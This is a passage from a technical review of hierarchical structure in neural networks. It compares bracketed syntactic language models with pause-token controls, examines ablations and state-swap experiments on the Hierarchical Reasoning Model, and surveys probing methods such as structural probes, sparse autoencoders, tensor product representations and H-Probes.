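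Much of the gain disappears when the network has already been trained on a lot of English text. GPT-2 scored 79.4 on SG before further training. Further training on newspaper text raised its score to 84.6, or to 85.5 with GiLT's layers in the upper half of the network.

The paper also shows the attention of one head for the sentence *Writing long reports every week is boring*. At *is*, the head in GiLT attends mainly to *Writing*, the core of the subject, while the corresponding head in an ordinary Transformer attends more to the nearest noun. This is the kind of behaviour one would hope for, but the example covers only one head and one sentence.

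### Removing the mask

The forced summary makes a Transformer Grammar readable, because a finished phrase can affect later predictions through only one position. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* tests whether this restriction is worth having. It compares sixteen networks, each about the size of the smallest GPT-2, in eight pairs. Both networks in a pair compute a summary of every finished phrase, but only one hides the phrase's parts from later positions.

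Removing this mask lowered perplexity in all eight pairs. In the pair closest to the original Transformer Grammar, perplexity fell from 22.3 to 18.1, and SG rose from 75.6 to 78.1. The study also tested four pairs on summarizing news articles and writing dialogue replies, and the network without the mask did better every time. On news summaries, it scored 2.7 to 4.3 points higher on ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary.

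The mask helped only when every phrase had exactly two parts, in which case hiding those parts raised SG by 0.7 to 2.3 points. The study's explanation is that a bottleneck improves grammar only if the network composes phrases well, which is easier with two parts than with many. But a network that read bracketed text with ordinary attention and no special summaries did best on both writing tasks.

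The study also repeated the comparison with trivial trees, using that simpler kind of network:

| Text | Perplexity | SG |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 17.3 | 64.1 |
| Brackets from parses | 20.0 | 73.1 |
| Left-branching brackets | 21.9 | 54.2 |
| Right-branching brackets | 21.2 | 42.5 |

The perplexities of the tree networks are upper bounds, because the calculation sums over only some of the possible trees for each sentence. Parses beat trivial trees modestly on perplexity and by 19 to 31 points on SG, so lengthening the text with arbitrary brackets is not enough to produce the gain. Trivial trees are a harsh comparison, though, because predicting their brackets is extra work for the network and the brackets may mislead it. Their poor results therefore don't show how much a network could gain from extra positions that do no harm.

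### Brackets against meaningless tokens

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, made the fairer comparison. Brackets make a text about 2.4 times as long, and doubling the closing ones makes it about 3.2 times as long. Every additional symbol gives a Transformer another position at which to compute and store something, so a network might benefit from the brackets even if it ignored the phrases. Wang and colleagues used two kinds of control:

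- Pause tokens. The network reads plain text with one or two copies of a learned but meaningless token after every token of the text. This makes the text two or three times as long and provides no information about grammar.
- Shuffled brackets. The network reads the usual brackets in the wrong places. *Cats chase mice* might become `(S VP) Cats (VP chase S) mice`.

The comparison covered twelve configurations: plain text and eleven ways of adding brackets, including the shuffled ones. The networks in the next table had about 100 million parameters and were trained on BBC news. The pause-token networks in the last two rows are extra controls. Attention is ordinary unless marked otherwise, and the "summaries" column gives ROUGE scores on news articles.

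| Network | SG | BLiMP | Summaries | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 69.8 | 70.8 | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Brackets | 81.4 | 81.0 | 22.8 | 14.7 |
| Closing brackets doubled | 79.5 | 81.5 | 23.0 | 14.7 |
| Closing brackets tripled | 81.6 | 83.4 | 22.4 | 14.8 |
| Closing brackets only | 85.4 | 81.0 | 22.4 | 15.1 |
| Neighbouring closing brackets merged | 78.3 | 81.4 | 22.7 | 14.7 |
| Shuffled brackets | 76.6 | 67.8 | 21.6 | 17.9 |
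| Forced summary (Transformer Grammar) | 79.2 | 83.3 | 20.2 | 16.4 |
| Summary, words stay visible | 78.6 | 81.8 | 21.9 | 14.7 |
| The same, with both closing brackets visible | 78.7 | 83.6 | 22.1 | 14.7 |
| Half the heads ordinary, half with forced summary | 78.8 | 82.8 | 22.2 | 14.5 |
| Half the heads with words visible, half with forced summary | 75.8 | 83.1 | 21.9 | 14.6 |
| One pause token | 75.1 | 70.9 | 22.4 | 14.9 |
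| Two pause tokens | 77.0 | 72.6 | 22.3 | 15.1 |

Two pause tokens raised the SG score by 7.2 points, about three-quarters of the gain from doubled brackets. On BLiMP they added only 1.8 points, while the doubled brackets added 10.7. Shuffled brackets also helped only on SG, where they scored well above plain text, and they scored below it on BLiMP. Wang and colleagues scored the shuffled network like plain text, without adding up the probabilities of many trees, so its results aren't strictly comparable with those of the other bracket networks. At this size, much of the improvement on SG may have nothing to do with phrases, but the improvement on BLiMP requires brackets in the right places.

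With 500 million parameters, ordinary attention matched or beat the forced summary on every measure in the table. With doubled brackets, ordinary attention scored 80.7 on SG, 83.7 on BLiMP and 23.6 on summaries, compared with 79.6, 83.3 and 20.7 for the forced summary. It also had a lower perplexity, 13.9 compared with 15.5. These results agree with the *Systematic Study* on writing tasks. On SG, however, Sartran and colleagues found a small advantage for the mask, averaged over 100 training runs. The mask may therefore help a little with grammar, but it clearly makes the network worse at writing.

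The SG scores are not very stable. In an earlier group of 500-million-parameter networks, trained on a version of the BBC text with many repeated articles, the plain-text network scored 71.1 on SG, compared with 63.1 for the network with brackets and 66.0 for the one with doubled brackets. Yet both bracket networks beat the plain-text network by more than 11 points on BLiMP.

### One billion parameters

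Wang and colleagues trained their largest networks, which had 1 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, not counting the added brackets or pauses. All of these networks used ordinary attention, and none had a forced summary. The researchers tested them on eleven tasks, including science questions, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension.

| Network | Average of 11 tasks | BLiMP | SG |
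|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 53.20 | 79.65 | 88.01 |
| Brackets | 53.56 | 81.79 | 89.95 |
| Closing brackets doubled | 55.88 | 80.98 | 89.00 |
| One pause token | 55.17 | 80.83 | 86.54 |
| Two pause tokens | 55.80 | 80.36 | 86.59 |

The doubled brackets scored 2.68 points higher than plain text, but two meaningless pause tokens after each token of text did practically as well, so the gain is not clear evidence that syntax helps. The doubled brackets' lead of 0.08 points over the pause tokens depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where they were 4.2 points ahead. Without BoolQ, the pause tokens lead by 55.04 to 54.71. The pause tokens were significantly better on one other task, and the remaining nine showed no significant difference. The network with single brackets did worse than the one with a single pause token, mostly because it scored nine points lower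 on a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short text.

The bracket networks even had one advantage in this comparison. In these tasks, they received a parser's trees for every question and every possible answer, whereas the pause tokens given to the other networks carried no information about the text.

Both bracket networks scored higher than both pause-token networks on the two grammar tests, BLiMP and SG, but the margins are small. The doubled brackets are only 0.15 points ahead of one pause token on BLiMP and 2.4 points ahead of two pause tokens on SG. SG scores also vary by chance between training runs. Their standard deviation was about 2 points among the smaller networks of Sartran and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues appear to have trained each of these large networks only once. The lead is probably real, since the bracket networks won all eight comparisons with pause tokens,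 although these comparisons aren't independent. It is much smaller than the lead on BLiMP in the networks trained on news, but it isn't clear that size is the reason, because the training text changed too.

### What a closing bracket holds

Wang and colleagues suggest three reasons why brackets might help a network with ordinary attention. Having to predict the brackets may teach it about phrases. The brackets may let it do extra computation where phrases end. Or the closing brackets may act as "summary points", where the network learns to store the information it needs about a phrase. Only the last would give people something like the phrase vectors of a Tree-LSTM to inspect, and Wang and colleagues say they did not test it directly.

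Two results are consistent with the idea. At 100 million parameters, the network that read only closing brackets had the highest SG score, so opening brackets seem unnecessary for this kind of grammar. In Sartran and colleagues' probes, the closing brackets of the network with ordinary attention held more information about the words in a phrase than the forced summaries did. Neither result shows that the network uses the information in the bracket for later predictions. With ordinary attention, it can still attend directly to *an* and *essay* when it predicts *quickly* in *Write an essay quickly*.

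People can read a parse off the brackets of such a network, and training with real brackets makes it better at grammar. But the vector at a closing bracket isn't necessarily the network's representation of the phrase. Wang and colleagues note that settling this would require intervening on internal vectors or attention patterns. For instance, one could stop later words from attending to closing brackets while leaving the words of the phrase visible. If the network still made verbs agree with distant subjects, it would not need the closing brackets as phrase summaries for agreement.

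## Hierarchical Reasoning Model: a slow and a fast recurrent state

Experiments that alter the internal state of a trained network are missing for most of the language models above, but they exist for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). HRM solves puzzles on grids instead of processing sentences, and its hierarchy is one of speed: it has two recurrent states, one that changes often and one that changes rarely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. It has only 27 million parameters, and they trained it separately on three kinds of puzzle, with about 1,000 examples of each:

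- Sudoku-Extreme: Sudokus so hard that a good solver program has to backtrack 22 times on average.
- Maze-Hard: finding the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze.
- ARC-AGI: working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid.

HRM solved 55.0% of the Sudokus, 74.5% of the mazes and 40.3% of the public tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI. A Transformer of the same size that answered in a single pass solved 21.0% of the ARC-AGI tasks and none of the Sudokus or mazes.

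### Two states and an outer loop

The slow state $z_H$ and the fast state $z_L$ each contain a vector of 512 numbers for every cell of the grid. Two four-layer Transformers, $f_H$ and $f_L$, update them:

$$z_L(t) = f_L\big(z_L(t-1),\; z_H(t-1),\; x\big)$$

$$z_H(t) = \begin{cases} f_H\big(z_H(t-1),\; z_L(t)\big) & \text{if } t \text{ is a multiple of } T \\ z_H(t-1) & \text{at all other timesteps.} \end{cases}$$

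Here $t$ counts the timesteps and $x$ is the puzzle, converted to vectors. With the usual setting of $T = 2$, HRM goes through four timesteps before it gives an answer:

| Timestep | Fast state | Slow state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | updates | stays the same |
| 2 | updates | updates |
| 3 | updates | stays the same |
| 4 | updates | updates, then gives the answer |

The output layer takes only the slow state as input. The slow state updates on a fixed schedule, as in the Clockwork RNN, but here the fast state also feeds into the slow one.

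These four timesteps make up a segment. HRM can then run another segment on the same puzzle, starting from the states it has just computed. This outer loop runs for up to 16 segments, or 64 fast updates and 32 slow ones. In training, HRM outputs an answer and adjusts its weights after every segment. To save memory, the training algorithm traces the error back only through the last update of each state.

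HRM also learns when to stop. It computes two scores from the slow state, one for stopping with the current answer and one for continuing, and stops when the first is higher. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, trains these scores by rewarding HRM for stopping on a correct answer. But Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, a review from MIT, that the released code doesn't use the scores at test time and nearly always runs every segment. When they made HRM use the scores to decide when to stop, it needed less computation but didn't become more accurate.

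### The claim that the slow state plans

Wang and colleagues say the slow module handles "slow, abstract planning" and the fast one handles "rapid, detailed computations". They took the idea from the brain, where some areas work on longer timescales than others.

"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" decoded the network's provisional answer at each timestep to see how it changed. In mazes, the network seemed to try several paths at once and then drop the bad ones. In Sudokus, it seemed to explore a solution and backtrack at dead ends. These decoded answers can't show which state does the planning, because each one comes from passing both states through the slow module.

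Their other evidence is the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions a state makes use of:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the state along one of its principal directions. If the variance is spread evenly over ten directions, the ratio is 10, and if nearly all of it lies along one direction, the ratio is close to 1. Over 100 Sudokus, the slow state had a ratio of 89.95 and the fast state 30.22. In an untrained HRM, the ratios were 40.75 for the slow state and 42.09 for the fast state, so the difference comes from training. Wang and colleagues compare this difference to the mouse cortex, where higher areas also use more dimensions, but they stress that the evidence is correlational.

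A simpler explanation for the difference is that the output layer reads only the slow state. That state therefore has to hold a different answer for every puzzle, which may take many dimensions whether or not the state is used for planning. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) argues that the slow state is just the current answer in vector form. In a Sudoku example, decoding the slow state gives the solution, while decoding the fast state doesn't.

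### How much the hierarchy helps

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM in August 2025. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, keeping everything else the same, including the outer loop. Without any tuning, this network came within about 5 points of HRM. HRM's greater use of computation may explain part of that gap.

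The outer loop mattered far more. Adding one extra pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. Training with up to 16 passes raised the score by more than 15 points even when the network was allowed only one pass when answering.

Ge and colleagues removed the slow module and doubled the number of layers in the fast one. The resulting network did as well as HRM or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

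Two states at first seemed to work best in experiments with HRM's successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network that updates both states. TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudokus with two states, 71.9% with one and 77.6% with seven.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, then found a way to manage with one state. Each entry of their state $s$ has a fixed rate $a$ between 0 and 1, and changes by

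$$s \leftarrow (1-a)\,s + a\,o,$$

where $o$ is the network's latest output for that entry. An entry with a rate of 1 keeps only the latest output, while one with a rate of 1/49 keeps 98% of its old value. The output layer reads only the slower half of the entries. The table gives accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme at the end of training, averaged over two runs.

| Network | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| TRM, two states | 77.3% |
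| One state, no averaging | 55.0% |
| One state, same rate for every entry | 81.9% |
| One state, range of rates, answer read from all entries | 86.9% |
| One state, range of rates, answer read from slow entries | 91.2% |

TRM gets worse late in training, but the best one-state network still beats TRM, by 92.1% to 88.3%, when each is judged at its best point. On mazes the two are about equal. A range of speeds therefore helps with Sudoku, but it doesn't require separate states for planning and details. Glass and colleagues argue that slow updates help by preventing overfitting. Similarly, Gu and colleagues found that a range of memory lengths gave most of the benefit of ON-LSTM without an enforced order. The benefit may also depend on the task. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compares several of these designs under the same training conditions in six domains and finds that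 explicit hierarchy helps in only some of them.

### Swapping states between puzzles

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied what the two states do in trained HRMs. They first confirmed that the hierarchy isn't needed for accuracy. A recurrent Transformer with a single state and the same number of parameters solved 51.4% of 500 Sudokus, slightly more than HRM, while a Transformer that made only one pass solved almost none. The comparison favors the single-state network, because 51.4% is its best result from four points in training, and the other three were between 25% and 34%.

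They then altered one state at a time while HRM was solving a puzzle, either setting it to zero or replacing it with the same state from a different puzzle. The table shows the change in percentage points, for correct cells in Sudoku and for valid paths from start to goal in mazes. Without intervention, HRM got about 80% of cells right and found a valid path in over 90% of mazes.

| Intervention | Sudoku, slow state | Sudoku, fast state | Maze, slow state | Maze, fast state |
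|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero in every segment | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Set to zero in the last segment only | −26.0 | −1.0 or less | −38.5 | −4.5 or less |
| Replace in the fifth segment | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Replace in the last segment | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | −43 or more |

In Sudoku, the slow state holds the developing solution. Replacing this state in the last segment ruins the answer, as expected, because the output layer reads it directly. Replacing it in the fifth segment is more informative, because HRM still had the original puzzle as input and eleven more segments to recover. Its answer still shifted towards the other puzzle, and it even overwrote some of the given digits.

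The role of the fast state in Sudoku is less clear. Setting it to zero in every segment hurt accuracy as much as zeroing the slow state, and left about 62% of cells correct, roughly what the one-pass Transformer achieved. Yet freezing it at an early value made almost no difference, while freezing the slow state near the start lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. HRM apparently needs a reasonable fast state, but not an up-to-date one.

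In mazes, the roles are different. HRM finds most of the path early, and the share of valid paths rises from 25% after the first segment to 89% after the second. From then on, replacing the fast state with one from another maze severely damaged performance, while replacing the slow state this way had little effect until the last segment. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the fast state carries the intermediate path and the slow state matters mainly for the final output. But zeroing the fast state in any one segment did less harm, lowering performance by at most 4.5 points, so HRM can evidently rebuild the path when it is missing.

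The route through a maze is the closest thing to a plan in any of these tasks, and it is in the fast state. This doesn't fit the claim that the slow state plans and the fast state works out details.

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested the related idea that the slow state handles the whole grid while the fast state handles small areas. They added noise to one cell's vector and measured how much of the resulting change stayed nearby. On mazes, 37% of the change in HRM's slow state stayed within one step along the path, compared with 2.6% by chance. In both HRM and TRM, changes in the slow state were at least as local as those in the fast state on all three tasks. The changes spread more widely only over repeated updates.

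### Gradual improvement or a lucky guess

Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as gradually refining its solution, which is true on average. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, looked at individual Sudokus and found that the error usually stays about level for many segments and then suddenly drops to zero. The average error falls smoothly because these drops happen at different times. In some failures, HRM reaches a wrong answer and stays there.

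HRM also failed on some Sudokus with only one empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed this, and overall accuracy rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. Giving HRM more attempts, by altering the puzzle and using several trained versions of the network, raised accuracy to 96.9%. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM appears to guess rather than reason. Its provisional answers often don't form a step-by-step argument, though "guess" may be too strong for a network whose first attempt is right on half of these Sudokus.

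### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Knowing which state holds the solution doesn't explain how HRM finds it. Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes to detect whether a digit breaks a Sudoku rule by appearing twice in its row, column or box. At the last segment, the probes were right about 88% of the time for either state. To test whether HRM uses this information, they also removed the direction $\hat{w}$ that each probe had found:

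$$z \leftarrow z - (z \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

This did no more damage than removing random directions.

HRM may still use information about broken rules. This method removes only the direction one probe found, unlike Elazar and colleagues' repeated erasure. Probes trained from different random starts found noticeably different directions, so removing one probably leaves much of the information in place. Some of the probes are also weaker than their accuracy suggests. The probe for whether a cell is correct was right 82.5% of the time, but HRM fills in about 82% of cells correctly, so always guessing "correct" would do about as well.

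Probes can find only properties that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own set of features. It is a small network, trained separately, that turns a vector $z$ into a longer list of features $a$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$a = \max(0,\, W_e z + b_e), \qquad \hat{z} = W_d\, a + b_d.$$

Training minimises $\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$. The first term makes the copy $\hat{z}$ accurate, and the second keeps most features $a_i$ at zero. Researchers hope each feature then stands for one thing a person can name, such as "this digit is repeated in its row". To test a feature, they set it to zero, rebuild the vector and let the network continue.

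None of the 2,048 features in Rodrigues and Kang's main autoencoder clearly matched a single Sudoku property. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of correct cells by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random ones. In mazes, the same removals lowered the share of valid paths by 3.0 and 3.4 points, respectively. With 16 features, the most active ones mattered more (3.1 points compared with 2.1), but this difference disappeared with 32 or more. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM's computation is spread across the whole state instead of depending on a few important features.

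The autoencoder itself may explain the result. By their count, 704 of its features were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. A random 50 would therefore include about 44 features that are rarely or never active, yet removing them did as much damage as removing the 50 most active. In both cases, HRM continues with a rebuilt vector that differs slightly from the original, and this error alone might account for the drop of about 3 points. The same explanation would also fit a second HRM, which they trained by tracing errors back through a whole segment. It lost 29.64 points without its top 50 features and 29.63 without a random 50. Rebuilding the vector without removing any features would show how much of the damage comes from the rebuilding.

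### Two states to intervene on

Rodrigues and Kang suggest that hierarchy can be an "inductive bias for interpretability" because, even if it adds little accuracy, it gives researchers two states they can alter separately. Their swaps support this. Replacing one state had very different effects from replacing the other, so they learned something about the trained network that they couldn't have learned from its accuracy.

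But Rodrigues and Kang did not try the same swaps on the single-state Transformer, so it is unclear how much easier HRM is to study. With one state, researchers would not need to ask which state holds the solution, and they could still replace that state partway through or alter only some of its entries. The names of HRM's states were also a poor guide to what they do. Rodrigues and Kang had to discover the roles by experiment, and the roles differed between Sudoku and mazes.

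They also ran the swaps on only one trained HRM for each task. The Gumbel Tree-LSTM and GPST learned different structures in each training run, and HRM might likewise store the maze path in the slow state in another run. Repeating the swaps on several HRMs trained from different random starts would show whether the slow and fast states keep the same roles.

A network can have parts that researchers can replace separately without having separate modules. Glass and colleagues' network has a single state whose entries are sorted from fast to slow, so researchers could replace only the slow half, or only the slowest tenth. This would offer finer control than HRM's two states, and the network also solves more Sudokus than HRM. But Glass and colleagues tested only its accuracy and did not try replacing parts of the state.

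## Ordinary language models: hierarchy with no built-in tree

The language models that most people use have no tree, segment boundaries or slow state that a researcher could read or replace. They may still develop some hierarchy in training, because it helps them predict words. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post by John Hewitt, gives the example *The chef who went to the store was out of food*. The sentence contains the words *the store was out of food*, but the chef is out of food, not the store, and a model that gets this wrong will predict the text that follows less accurately.

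### Agreement in nonsense sentences

Some of the early evidence came from grammar tests. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, trained plain LSTMs on Wikipedia text in four languages. They tested whether the networks could make a word agree with an earlier one at least three words before it. To stop the networks from relying on meaning, they also replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words with random words of the same grammatical form. *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. The network passes if it assigns a higher probability to *finds* than to *find*.

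The last two columns show results on the nonsense sentences for two simpler models, an LSTM that sees only five words at a time and a model based on counts of five-word sequences.

| Language | LSTM, real sentences | LSTM, nonsense | Five-word LSTM, nonsense | Word counts, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% | 78.0% | 52.8% |
| English | 81.0% | 74.1% | 58.2% | 43.4% |
| Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 61.7% |
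| Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% | 85.7% | 56.8% |

Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5% on the real sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, only about three points better than the LSTM.

The LSTMs clearly track agreement in sentences whose words make no sense together, but it is less clear how much hierarchy this requires. On nonsense sentences in Hebrew and Russian, the LSTM limited to five words scored only about three points lower than the full LSTM. The gap in English is 16 points, but the English test is built from only 41 original sentences. In some of the Italian sentences, adjectives between the two words that must agree are also singular or plural to match, so the network can copy the number from a nearer word.

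A correct verb form also doesn't show where the network stores grammatical information. *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2018) looked for this information in four LSTM networks, one trained for parsing, one for translation, one for language modelling and one for labelling who did what to whom. A small nonlinear probe took each layer's vector for a word and predicted the word's part of speech and the labels of the three smallest phrases containing it. In *Write an essay quickly*, the phrase labels for *an* are noun phrase, verb phrase and verb phrase.

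Blevins and colleagues conclude that deeper layers encode higher levels of the tree. The translation network fits this well. Its first layer was best for parts of speech, its third for the smallest phrase and its fourth for the two larger ones. The language model shows only a weaker version of the pattern, because the second of its four layers was best for all four labels. From the first layer to the second, accuracy on the label of the largest phrase rose from 47.0%, hardly better than the 45.1% for always guessing the word's most common label, to 64.2%. Accuracy on parts of speech rose much less, from 90.9% to 93.6%.

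### The structural probe

Separate labels for each word don't add up to a tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced the distance probe, which looks for whole dependency trees. Its linear map is a matrix $B$, and the squared distance between words $i$ and $j$ after the mapping is

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big).$$

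Training brings this as close as possible to $d_T(i,j)$, the number of links between the two words in an annotated tree, over every pair of words in every sentence $s$:

$$\min_B \sum_s \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \big|\, d_T(i,j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \,\big|.$$

Squared distances suit trees because each link can have its own direction. Suppose the new space puts *Write* at (0, 0, 0), *essay* at (1, 0, 0), *an* at (1, 1, 0) and *quickly* at (0, 0, 1). Each link is then one unit long. The path from *an* to *quickly* has three links at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between the two words is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of links. To read a tree from a real model, Hewitt and Manning take the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. A second probe matches the squared length of each word's vector to the word's depth below the root, and the word nearer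 the root is the head of each link.

On the *Wall Street Journal* test set, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links, ignoring direction, from a middle layer of the larger BERT model and 77.0% from ELMo, an LSTM language model from 2018. Linking every word to the next recovers 48.9%. The best baseline, an LSTM layer with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors, reaches 59.8%. Most of the links are therefore available without training on context, but BERT's training adds more than 20 points. The probe needed only 64 to 128 dimensions, compared with 1,024 in each vector.

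Researchers still use this probe. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies a 64-dimensional version to current models, and *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends the method to cover the direction and type of each link.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested both versions on BERT, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. The probes did much better than simple baselines overall, and unpredictable words barely affected them. But they were biased towards links between nearby words. Putting three words between a subject and its verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. Even *The mouse by the cat moves* was difficult, because *cat* stands next to the verb. The probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and produced more wrong parses than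 correct ones.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes for the probe's errors. The probe's training sentences contain mostly links between neighbouring words, the model may store syntax in a form that no linear map can recover, or the model itself may have the structure wrong. In the first two cases, a person who trusted the probe would wrongly attribute the error to the model.

A model does not necessarily use the information a probe finds in it. Agarwal and colleagues found no overall link between probe scores and BLiMP accuracy, but found one for a single phenomenon, the agreement of words such as *himself*. They then trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are in meaning, which has nothing to do with sentence structure. Its scores also correlated strongly with accuracy on one part of BLiMP, the tests of irregular word forms. A correlation with a single phenomenon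 is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the syntax a probe finds.

### Fillers and roles

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, which describe a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as subject or object. The roles explicitly encode each word's position, which distances in a tree don't show.

Suppose the fillers are *cats* = (1, 2) and *dogs* = (3, 1), and the roles are subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). The tensor product of a filler and a role is a matrix that contains every product of their entries. Leaving out the verb, *cats chase dogs* becomes

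$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\2 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

*Dogs chase cats* gives the same columns in the opposite order. Adding the word vectors without roles would give (4, 3) for both sentences. Multiplying the matrix for *cats chase dogs* by the subject's role vector picks out the first column, (1, 2), which identifies *cats* as the subject. Words can be recovered exactly whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, although the general calculation uses a separate "unbinding" vector for each role.

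A trained network is unlikely to arrange its numbers this neatly, so the version for analysing networks adds a linear map:

$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

Here $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the filler and role vectors, and vec lays the matrix out as a single vector. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use a method called DISCOVER to learn the fillers, the roles, $W$ and $b$ from a network's vectors. They then replace the network's vectors with the formula's and check whether the output changes. The original 2019 version of the method covered only recurrent networks. The new paper applies it to seven large language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20b, and reports that the models' behaviour stays largely the same after the replacement.

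The formula also lets researchers edit the model's representation of a sentence. In *the clever doctor helped the lawyer*, they can move *clever* from the role of subject adjective to that of object adjective. The model then behaves as if its input were *the doctor helped the clever lawyer*. The formula also works for combinations of word and role that were missing when DISCOVER learned it, such as *scientist* as a subject. This is much better evidence that the model uses these roles than a probe's accuracy, because the edit changes the model's behaviour in a way that the researchers predicted.

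Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show that the same formula explains why several other methods work. For instance, a linear probe for the subject does the same thing as the multiplication that picked out *cats*. They calculated probes directly from the fitted formula, and these were about as accurate as trained ones. They also used the formula to calculate patches for activation patching, which replaces a vector in one run of a model with a vector from another, much like the swaps in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The effects of the calculated patches had a correlation of 0.9998 with those of real ones across the layers and word positions of OLMo-2-13B.

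However, every sentence in these tests followed the pattern *the actor will see the chef*, and the researchers themselves specified the three roles (subject, verb and object), which form a flat list. A role can also be a position in a tree, such as "the left part of the right part", but Zhang and McCoy leave syntax trees to future work. The formula also fits language models less closely than models built to represent whole sentences. It explains over 60% of the variation in the vectors of the former and over 90% in the latter.

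### H-Probes

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, look for hierarchy in a model's reasoning instead of its grammar. They studied six models based on Alibaba's Qwen: three reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and three chat models with 1.8, 7 and 14 billion. In the main task, the prompt shows a small tree with shuffled labels and asks for the shortest path between two of its points, or through three of them in order:

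```
        5
      /   \
     0     3
    / \   / \
   6   2 4   1
```

The path from 6 to 4 is 6, 0, 5, 3, 4. The largest reasoning model got 88.5% of 1,000 such problems exactly right, and the largest chat model got 17.9%.

The experiment has three steps:

1. Record the model's vectors for the labels in its answer, and keep only the ten directions in which they vary most.
2. Train one probe to map these vectors into a space of two to five dimensions where distances match the tree, and another to find a single direction that matches depth.
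3. Remove the directions that both probes found, using $x \leftarrow x - HH^{\top}x$, where the columns of $H$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. Then let the model answer again.

Dawes and colleagues fit the distance between points to the number of links between them in the tree, whereas Hewitt and Manning fit the squared distance. No arrangement of points can match the tree above exactly, because the neighbours of 0 (5, 6 and 2) are each two links apart, and 0 can't lie halfway between every pair of them. The distance probe still worked well for the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, including on trees with three or four levels below the root after training on trees with one or two. The depth probe transferred poorly, with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3.

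Removing the probes' six directions from one layer of this model damaged its answers about as much as removing the six directions in which its activations vary most during reasoning. Removing high-variation directions is a tougher control than removing random ones. But the probes were limited to ten high-variation directions, so removing almost any six of those might do considerable damage, whether or not they represent the tree.

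Dawes and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, with 400 written solutions from each of the two 14-billion-parameter models. These solutions contain no ready-made tree, so they used another language model to judge which earlier steps each step depended on. This produced a graph in which one step can depend on several others. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after each removal, on problems the model had originally solved.

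| Directions removed | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Both | 4.40 | 39.02 |

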